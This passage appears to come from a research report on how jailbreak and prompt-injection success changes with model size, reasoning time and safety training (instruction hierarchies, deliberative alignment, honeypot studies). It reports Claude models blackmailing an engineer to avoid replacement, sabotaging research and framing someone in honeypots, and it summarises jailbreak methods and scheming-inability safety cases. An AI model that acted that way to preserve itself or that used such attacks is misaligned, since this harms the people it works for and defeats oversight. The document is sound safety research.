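This produces an S-shaped curve, in which the success rate changes quickly in the middle and levels off near 0% and 100%. The table applies the formula to an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro. A request counts as a success if at least one attempt at it worked.

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
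|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 80% |
| 45% | 0.61 | 56% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 75% | −0.69 | 12% |
| 85% | −1.33 | 4% |

The curve for one model family, Qwen2.5, also came close to predicting the success rates against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had not used to fit the curve.

For a fixed attacker, attacks succeeded less often on better models, the opposite of what we would expect if models mainly lost protection as they became less ignorant. But these attacks used ordinary language, which even the weak targets could mostly read, so d was already high in the product d × (1 − r) × c. The study therefore mainly shows that r, the refusal rate, tends to rise with capability. It provides little evidence about requests that weak models cannot read. Brian Huang and colleagues had found that more capable models were easier to jailbreak with attacks in invented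 codes.

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) were much harder to jailbreak than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the reason is heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so Meta's newer models were more capable but not always harder to jailbreak.

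The formula also implies that a model can become less safe without changing. If the target stays at 60% and the best available attacker improves from 60% to 85%, the predicted success rate of attacks rises from 31% to 82%.

The researchers used the curve to forecast how well people will do as attackers, assuming a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. They predicted that such a person would succeed 31% of the time against a model with the same score and 11% of the time against one that scores 95%. This forecast is shaky because a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of a person's skill at manipulation, and people share tricks and learn new ones. AISI's experience fits the predicted trend, since its experts now need longer to jailbreak some systems, though they have still succeeded every time.

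### Size with and without safety training

Panfilov and colleagues compared finished products, each with its developer's own safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, separated the effect of size from that of safety training. They used Pythia models, which share an architecture and a public training set and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

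The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers, such as ones that labelled emails as spam or not. They then added a short string of tokens to each text to try to make the model change its answer. They counted only the texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, because otherwise a model too weak for the task would have looked easy to attack.

Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In judging whether film reviews were positive, one attack worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In detecting spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

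The researchers then used adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a model and added the attacked texts to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of safety.

This safety training also carried over to unfamiliar attacks better in larger models, but only if the attacks were fairly similar to those used in training. When the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones gained less from the training. No model resisted reliably when the attacker moved the string to the beginning.

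At every size, attackers still had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could cancel the gain by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Applying this trend to models that write open-ended answers is a long extrapolation from small classifiers.

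More recent studies of chat models also disagree about the effect of model size. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent twelve models 400 harmful requests in plain English, then sent the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows the two model families that Pal tested at three sizes. Replies to the jailbreaks are labeled "unclear" if they neither clearly refused nor clearly answered.

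| Model | Success, plain | Success, jailbreak | Unclear | Jailbreak success minus unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

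Jailbreaks succeeded much less often against the largest models. The last column shows Pal's stress test, which assumes, as an extreme case, that the automatic judge wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success. On that assumption, the 20-point difference between the two smaller Qwen models almost disappears, but the drop to the largest model remains.

Size may not be the cause of that drop. Pal ran the small models on a single graphics card with their parameters rounded to save memory, but ran the large ones through commercial services, which may add filters. The settings for choosing each token also varied. Across model families, size predicted jailbreak success poorly. Jailbreaks worked 25.4% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41.0% of the time on Mistral's much larger Mixtral 8x7B.

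*JailBound* (2026) instead reports that its attacks worked best on a mid-sized model in each of three families: the 14-billion-parameter model in Qwen2.5, the 9-billion one in Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion one in Gemma. One would expect this pattern if models learn to understand requests before they learn to refuse them reliably, although success rates alone cannot show that this is the reason. Pal tested no Qwen2.5 model between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and so could have missed a peak in attack success in that range.

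### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise without any improvement in its safeguards. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely such scores follow general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

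| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | It resists them | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
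| WMDP biology | It lacks knowledge related to weapons | −87.5% |

A company could train a larger model and present its higher ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, not whether it acts on it. This difference matters for misuse because a model that recognises a harmful request may still answer it.

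The WMDP result directly measures ignorance of dangerous biology. Unless a developer acts to prevent it, models learn more about this subject as they improve in general, so the protection their ignorance provides weakens.

Ren and colleagues' jailbreak results seem to contradict those of Panfilov and colleagues, who cite them as support. Ren and colleagues scored resistance rather than success, so their negative correlations mean that more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat less. The correlations are weak, and differences between companies could explain them. For example, a Mistral model has the highest capability score in their published sample, and another Mistral model refused far fewer plain harmful requests than its rivals in a test by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

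### What else changes between two models

When a company releases a better model, it usually changes the safety training too. Suppose a cipher jailbreaks one model and fails on its successor. The new model may understand the harm better, or the developer may have trained it to refuse messages in that particular cipher. The success rates would be the same in either case, but a new cipher would probably work only if the developer had trained the model against the first one.

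The number of attempts can affect an attack's measured success more than the model does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that compared two attacks on the same model. The study judged one attack on a single reply per request and the other on the best of 392 replies. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

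They also sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, without any jailbreak and with a setting that made the replies unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. An earlier study reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests. Some of the requests were not really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which raises both figures.

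Attackers also improve between tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes using one model to try out prompts on a target model and revise them. When an internal model trained only to be helpful attacked a GPT-5 series model this way, it succeeded more often as it used more computation. A company that reruns last year's jailbreaks on this year's model may therefore report an improvement that would not hold against a current attacker.

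Most large studies use a language model to judge whether an attack worked, and the judge may make different mistakes on different models. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured success rate as:

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30% would produce the 60% figure, and rates of 76% and 16% would produce the 46% figure. The models would appear to differ in safety even though only the judge's errors differ.

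Such errors are common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had marked as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (about 22%) of them harmful. Four other automatic judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. They would do better on an ordinary test, because the sample left out the obvious refusals that the first judge had already marked as harmless.

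Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, so a comparison between model sizes may be biased even when the same judge scores every reply. Attacks that generate thousands of replies also give the judge more chances to produce false positives. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for these errors.

Replies that make no sense can make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is. A test that counts everything except a harmful answer as safe will count a confused model's nonsense as safe. A judge that reacts to alarming words may count a garbled reply as a successful attack. Even a coherent harmful reply may be of no use to anyone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming exercises usually stop once harmful text appears, and that reports rarely compare the model's help with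 what the same person could have done using a web search.

### A test that could tell the causes apart

To find out whether a safeguard depends on a model's ignorance, a tester needs one family of models from the same generation, preferably in five or more sizes. With only two or three, a peak at a middle size is easy to miss. Every model should get the same safety training and the same settings for choosing tokens, and face the same attacker with the same number of attempts. The tester can then repeat the experiment with a stronger attacker to see how much of the protection remains.

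Suppose the safeguard is that models cannot read a certain cipher. The tester would measure the three factors of the product separately:

- For d, the tester encodes harmless messages and asks the model what they mean. Harmful messages would not work here, because a refusal could look like a failure to read.
- For r, the tester sends harmful requests that the model can read, along with harmless ones on similar subjects, to check that the model is reacting to the harm and not to the cipher.
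- For c, the tester encodes harmless questions with known answers and marks the replies to those that the model has read correctly. Including the others would count reading failures twice.

People should also check a sample of the replies from each model, so that the tester can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

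This correction gives 50% for both models in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. It is unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. In Pal's plain-English test, a false alarm rate of 1.8% would have been enough to explain all the apparent successes against the safest models. The margin of error also depends on the number of requests, and with 400 it can be as large as 5 percentage points in either direction.

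The tester should publish a forecast for the next model before testing it. The forecast below uses invented numbers and assumes that each step up in model size multiplies the odds of d by 6, r by 3 and c by 2.

| Model | d (reads it) | r (then refuses) | c (quality) | d × (1 − r) × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| 4 billion | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 16 billion | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 32% |
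| 64 billion (forecast) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 21% |

Based on the separate factors, a tester would expect the danger to fall, because the model can hardly get better at reading the cipher but can still refuse much more often. Based only on the last column, where the danger rises from 4.5% to 32%, the tester would expect it to keep rising. If the 64-billion-parameter model refused only half the requests, the combined figure would be about 43%. The tester could then tell from the refusal rate, but not from the combined figure, that refusals had stopped improving.

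Parts of this test already exist. Howe and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same safety training. Bin Safi measured how well some models could recover a request's meaning, separately from whether they refused it, and Zhu and colleagues measured answer quality using harmless questions. Combining these parts would be expensive, but developers often train smaller versions of a model anyway. The tester should also vary how long the models reason, as well as their size.

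A test that works only while a model cannot recognise it also depends on the model's ignorance. Researchers disagree on whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a steady increase with size, whereas *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) finds no uniform trend.

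### How long an inability argument lasts

Developers need such forecasts when they argue that a system is safe because it is unable to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* sets out what an inability argument has to show:

1. Testers have worked out how users, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the system, for example because its parameters were public.
2. They have designed proxy tasks, which are stand-ins that any system able to carry out those plans could also do.
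3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning meant to teach it to do them, and this fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities.
4. The system will keep failing them throughout the deployment window, the period that the argument covers.
5. The testers are about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers would be.

Most safeguards that depend on a model's ignorance would not meet this standard. A safeguard that relies on the model being unable to read a cipher would probably fail at the third step, since fine-tuning can teach a model a cipher. Filtering is a better candidate because the missing knowledge takes more retraining to add, but the developer would still have to show that the model cannot make dangerous use of documents a user supplies.

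The fifth step is hard to establish even for a model that never changes. Users can connect a model to other software that extends what it can do, and testers are unlikely to find the best combination before users do. *Safety Cases* suggests monitoring such software and reassessing the system when the software advances. Extending the deployment window would also require a new assessment, much as other industries must renew their safety certificates.

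A time limit on a safety case is not enough if the model changes before the limit expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked enough stealth or enough awareness of its own situation. The reviewers objected that this awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to improve abilities whose absence the argument relied on. They wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

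For the cipher, such an expiry condition might be that the model can decode more than 5% of harmless messages. The developer would repeat the test after every update and stop relying on the safeguard once the model passed that limit. The limit should be low enough to leave time to replace the safeguard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that by the time developers need arguments other than inability, the systems will probably be more dangerous and mistakes more serious. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life, not only at release.

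An expiry condition also has to track the right ability. DeepMind had assumed that severe harm would require the stealth of a highly skilled person. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment. A model could stay below every limit in a safety case and still cause harm in a way the case overlooked.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to an expired argument by adding a filter, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, it cannot do any of this to the copies other people have downloaded, so the deployment window has no end and the argument has to hold against every later attacker, fine-tuning method and search tool.

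Releasing the parameters also removes most of the alternatives to an inability argument. A user who has the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters and can train away its refusals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as an example the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm no matter how anyone modifies or uses it. It groups this claim with evidence that safety training makes a model refuse. Refusals cannot support that claim for an open-weight model, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove them. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 models and found that refusals were easier to remove from the larger ones.

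## Which safeguards get stronger as a model understands more?

A model that judges requests by their meaning can refuse the same harmful request in Zulu, in cipher or in a roundabout description, as long as it can work out what the user wants. As the model gets better at reading unfamiliar text, it has more chances to recognise harm. Developers have put much of their recent safety work into these understanding-dependent safeguards.

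Two things have to go right after the model has read a request. The model has to recognise that an answer would be harmful, and then it has to act on that. So the refusal rate r, from the product d × (1 − r) × c, splits into two parts:

r = u × f

Here u is the chance that the model recognises the harm in a request it has read, and f is the chance that it refuses after recognising it. The formula leaves out refusals for other reasons, such as a habit of refusing everything in cipher. If u is 0.70 and f is 0.80, the model refuses 56% of harmful requests. A model that recognised all of them but had the same f would refuse 80% and knowingly answer the other 20%. Better understanding should raise u, but it is much less clear that it raises f.

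Better reading also raises d, which works against the safeguard. If the model refuses the same share of what it reads as before, it gives more harmful answers in total. To become safer, it has to refuse a larger share.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Most earlier refusal training taught by example. The developer wrote a safety policy and used it to label or score answers, but the model saw only the results and had to infer the policy from them. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI describes the method in roughly these steps:

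1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Place the relevant part of the policy in front of each of many safety-related prompts, and have a model reason about the policy before it answers.
3. Keep the examples that a second model, which can also see the policy, scores well. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on what remains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model's scores reward answers that fit the policy.

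The deletion in step 3 matters most because it leaves examples whose reasoning refers to a policy missing from the prompt. The model can imitate these examples only by learning what the policy contains and when it applies. The method also doesn't need people to write answers.

OpenAI tested o1 on jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse. It scored the jailbreak results with goodness@0.1, the average score of the worst tenth of the model's replies when every jailbreak is tried on the same harmful request. With 35 jailbreaks, a model that withstood 31 and failed completely on four would score about zero for that request.

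o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time on the two tests combined, resisting more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless prompts. A model could improve on either test alone by refusing more of everything, or less. But o1 also reasoned at length and GPT-4o did not, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the policy.

A later study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, the model before safety training. Apparently, a model that has learned to reason about a policy can still behave as it would have without that training.

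### Ranking instructions by who gave them

A model can't always tell from an instruction's content whether it is harmful. An order to forward every email to an outside address is legitimate if it comes from the mailbox's owner, but it is an attack if it comes from a stranger's message that the model has opened. Researchers call instructions planted this way prompt injections.

A model receives a system message from the company running the application, messages from the user, and text from tools such as web search. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that many attacks succeed because models give all of this text the same authority. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system message over user messages, and user messages over tool output.

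They used two kinds of training example. For instructions that agree, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, a technique they call context ignorance. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an instruction to become a greeting bot and output only a greeting. The correct answer lists the verbs in that instruction, "are" and "output".

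Despite its name, context ignorance requires the trained model to understand a planted order well enough to see that it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. A model too weak to understand the order would also fail to obey it, but it would lose that protection once it could understand such orders.

The training improved resistance by 63% against attacks that try to extract the system message, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training, including jailbreaks. The second result suggests that the model had learnt something more general than a list of attacks. Explaining the ranking in the system message, without the training, worked much less well. The training also made the model refuse more often when harmless requests resembled jailbreaks or when users asked harmless questions about its system message.

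OpenAI has since added a rank for application developers between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure that starts with every possible reply and works down from the top rank:

allowed replies = replies allowed so far ∩ replies that this rank accepts

The symbol ∩ means the replies that belong to both sets. If no reply belongs to both, the model keeps the earlier set and ignores the conflicting instruction. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and a user asks the model to reply in Spanish and reveal the PIN. No reply satisfies both messages, so a model that applied the formula literally would discard the user's whole message. A sensible model would still reply in Spanish, but to do so it has to work out which part of the user's message conflicts with the system message.

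To train this skill, Guo and colleagues had one model attack another throughout training and revise its attacks after each failure. They kept the tasks simple enough for a short program to check the result, for example by searching the reply for the PIN, so that there was no judge for the trained model to fool. They also included harmless requests made to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini.

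| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people adapting their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe replies, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Conflicts between system and developer resolved correctly | 86% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 83% | 83% |
| Chats in which its reply beat o1's | 71% | 66% |

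The science score did not change, so the model became safer without becoming noticeably more knowledgeable. Training had helped GPT-5 mini make better use of what it already understood. The drop in the last row is a modest drawback, though a company selling a chatbot would care about it.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with an extended ranking of five levels, in which violations of the highest levels count as the most severe.

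### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Any written rule misses some cases. A model that knows what a rule is for could extend it to cases the rule's writers didn't foresee, and the two companies with the best-documented methods now say they want models to do this.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

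The revised Spec is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also has new guidance on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want. The Spec keeps the ranking of instructions, now as part of faithfulness to human intent.

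The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the Spec's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The Spec now tells models not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. A model that understood only the wording of a rule against deleting files might have another program delete them. Mowshowitz still finds the Spec more rule-based than Anthropic's constitution, which puts more weight on character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little guidance for hard cases.

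These documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec and that it is still exploring training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on whether teaching a model the reasons for good behavior works. The researchers used honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. For instance, the model might find that it can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training.

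| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of declining similar bait | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first set showed the right action, but training on them helped little. The last set contained no honeypots. In its conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, yet the training carried over to situations where the model itself had to act. It also improved the model's results in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on honeypots brought blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero, but that model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successor,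 Opus 4.5.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the examples with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways. Most of the advice conversations' effect came from a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the model took the bait in 19% of cases. The rewriting may have improved the explanations, the advice itself or both.

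In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not mention blackmail. Models also learned the content of the constitution better from ordinary documents than from the same material rewritten as chats. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and learn from chats mainly how to use those facts.

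This evidence about protection against misuse is indirect, because the honeypots test whether a model does wrong on its own initiative, whereas misuse starts with a person's harmful request. A model that can explain why blackmail is wrong may also be better at refusing to write a blackmail letter, but these tests do not measure that.

### Why some exposure to toxic text may help

A model may need to be trained on some harmful material to recognise it. Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models less likely to write such text but worse at identifying it.

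Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of models with increasing amounts of toxic text. The models trained on more toxic text were better at classifying it. They also produced more of it at first, but standard methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them.

The proposed explanation concerns the models' activations. A model can represent a concept as a direction in its activations, as with the harmfulness direction, and directions for different concepts may overlap. Deleting one then damages the other:

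share of the other concept lost = overlap²

Here overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and the share refers to squared length. In an invented example, if the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.6 with the direction for frank medical language, deleting the first would remove 36% of the second. With an overlap of 0.1, it would remove 1%. Li and colleagues found that toxicity became less entangled with other features as the amount of toxic text grew, which would let a developer suppress it with less damage to those features.

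Toxic text helps only up to a point, because too much can make toxicity harder to control. The best amount is unknown. The study covered only toxicity, so dishonesty or other unwanted behaviour might respond differently.

This finding need not conflict with the case for filtering out technical knowledge. A model that has learnt ordinary language can write an insult, so removing toxic text hardly lowers c, the quality of a harmful answer, and may lower u, the chance of recognising the harm. Growing a dangerous virus takes rare information, so removing laboratory procedures lowers c a good deal. The model can still learn from news reports and history books that biological weapons are dangerous and that it should not help to make them.

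The two aims do conflict when only an expert could spot the danger. A request to change one step in a laboratory procedure may look routine to a model that has never studied the subject. Filtered models can learn to refuse a whole subject, as Rathi and Radford found with medicine, but theirs were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could keep the technical text out of the main model's training data and use it to train a guard model, which would need protection from theft.

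### Does more time to think make a model safer?

Comparing reasoning times is fairer than comparing model sizes, because the same model, with the same safety training, can think for a shorter or longer time before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran this comparison on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training the models against the attacks or warning the models about them.

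The simplest tasks were arithmetic problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, where the attacker put text meant to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct number. As the model reasoned more, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests where the model read a web page with planted instructions.

For some attacks, the success rate rose and then fell as the model was given more time to reason. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the attack failed if the model had very little time, apparently because it could not work out the pattern it was supposed to copy. With somewhat more time, the model could follow the pattern and fell for the attack, and with more still it resisted. The product predicts the same rise and fall across models of increasing ability, but here it happened within a single model.

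Forty people then tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on subjects such as extremism and illicit behaviour, without knowing how long it was reasoning. They had to find 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning time, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
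|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The effort needed for a successful attack doubled from the lowest level to the highest, but it hardly changed between levels 2 and 4. The number of prompts carried over from other levels that worked differed by only one or two out of 80 between the three highest levels. Those figures may also exaggerate the weakness of level 1, because all the prompts tried there had worked against a model that reasoned for longer, while many of those tried at level 5 had worked only against weaker settings.

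More reasoning helped little when the rule was ambiguous. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain information relevant to a harmful request, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. In one case it rewrote a request for help concealing a harmful plan as a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. A model can fully understand that question and still have no sign of why the user wants the answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between their automatic judge, which counted such answers as harmful, and OpenAI's policies, which allowed them.

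They list four conditions for a safe reply: (1) the model must be able to separate the parts of its input, (2) a policy must exist, (3) the model must know the policy, and (4) the model must apply it correctly to unfamiliar cases. Extra reasoning helped only with the fourth. Ranking instructions addresses the first, and deliberative alignment addresses the third.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as Qwen3, like large commercial models, became more resistant when they reasoned for longer. But when other people could see the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less safe. A longer chain of thought presumably has more places where harmful material can appear, even if the model refuses in its final answer.

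The gain also depends on how well the model already resisted attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that robust models gained the most from extra computation, and that differences in model size did not explain the results. Reasoning helped most when the model had trained on material similar to the parts of the attack. It can therefore add to safety training but is a poor replacement for it.

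More reasoning time improves refusals, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, maximum thinking also made Opus 4.6 more accurate after a jailbreak. If extra thinking halves the share of requests that escape refusal but makes each harmful answer twice as useful, the danger stays the same.

### Larger models do not reliably obey better

There is less evidence on model size, and most of it concerns conflicts between instructions. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Llama with 70 billion parameters followed the system message 16.4% of the time when a user's instruction contradicted it, compared with 10.1% for the 8-billion version. But GPT-4o followed it 40.8% of the time, less than the 45.8% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *IHEval* that every model they tested became much worse at following instructions when those instructions conflicted.

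The larger models in *Control Illusion* were better at following instructions that did not conflict, so their weakness with conflicting instructions was not due to a general lack of ability. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that following an instruction and deciding which of two instructions should take priority are separate skills.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) is more encouraging about the effect of model size. It compares eight models, some of which favoured the system message, some the user and some neither. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system message had more influence on larger models. However, the conflicts were about formatting, word choice and style, and a model that follows a developer's rules on these might not follow rules about weapons.

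Studies of the newer training methods mostly don't compare models of different sizes. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini, so neither study shows whether a larger model would have gained more. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. They saw improvements in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Howe and colleagues gave models of many sizes the same adversarial training, but most were simple classifiers.

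A test of deliberative alignment could train several sizes of one model on the same policy with the same examples. The tester would ask each model whether a request breaks the policy, which estimates u, and separately send the request and count refusals, which gives r. Dividing r by u gives f. Suppose a small model identifies 70% of the harmful requests and refuses 56%, while a large one identifies 98% and refuses 78%. In both cases f is about 0.8, so the large model has become better at recognising harm but no better at acting on it. (A model might recognise more when asked directly than it does while writing an answer, which would make f look too low.)

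### Can a model understand a rule and break it anyway?

A model can recognize that an action may be wrong and take it anyway, and sometimes it writes down that it is doing so. In one honeypot transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, a model noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and called the matter an ethical gray area, but went ahead because the plan served its assigned goal. Teaching this model what blackmail is would not have changed its decision, because it had already recognized that the plan might qualify.

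The gap also shows up inside models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that Llama 3.1 8B usually sided with the user against the system message, but that its activations predicted which one it would follow. Changing those activations raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. The test covered only four kinds of conflict, but it suggests that the model could have obeyed more often than it did.

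Supporters of these methods can reply that training raises f as well as u. GPT-5 mini resisted far more attacks after training, although its science score stayed the same. Claude also handled the blackmail scenario differently after training on ethical advice. In a published transcript, it considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative, and accepted being shut down.

Such transcripts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. An article on BlueDot's blog raises this objection to deliberative alignment, citing Anthropic research that found written reasoning generally becomes less faithful as models become more capable. A developer who rewards good-looking reasoning might be training the model only to write well about rules. Testers can still measure whether the method works on the attacks they try, because refusal rates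 do not depend on the reasoning being faithful, but they have less reason to expect the same behaviour on new attacks.

A different worry is that anyone who can reason with a model can also mislead it. Arguments have no effect on a model that refuses every message containing a certain word, but a model that weighs reasons may accept a false one, for instance that the user is a doctor or that the company has approved an exception. A model that better understands why a rule exists may also be better at following an argument that the rule does not apply.

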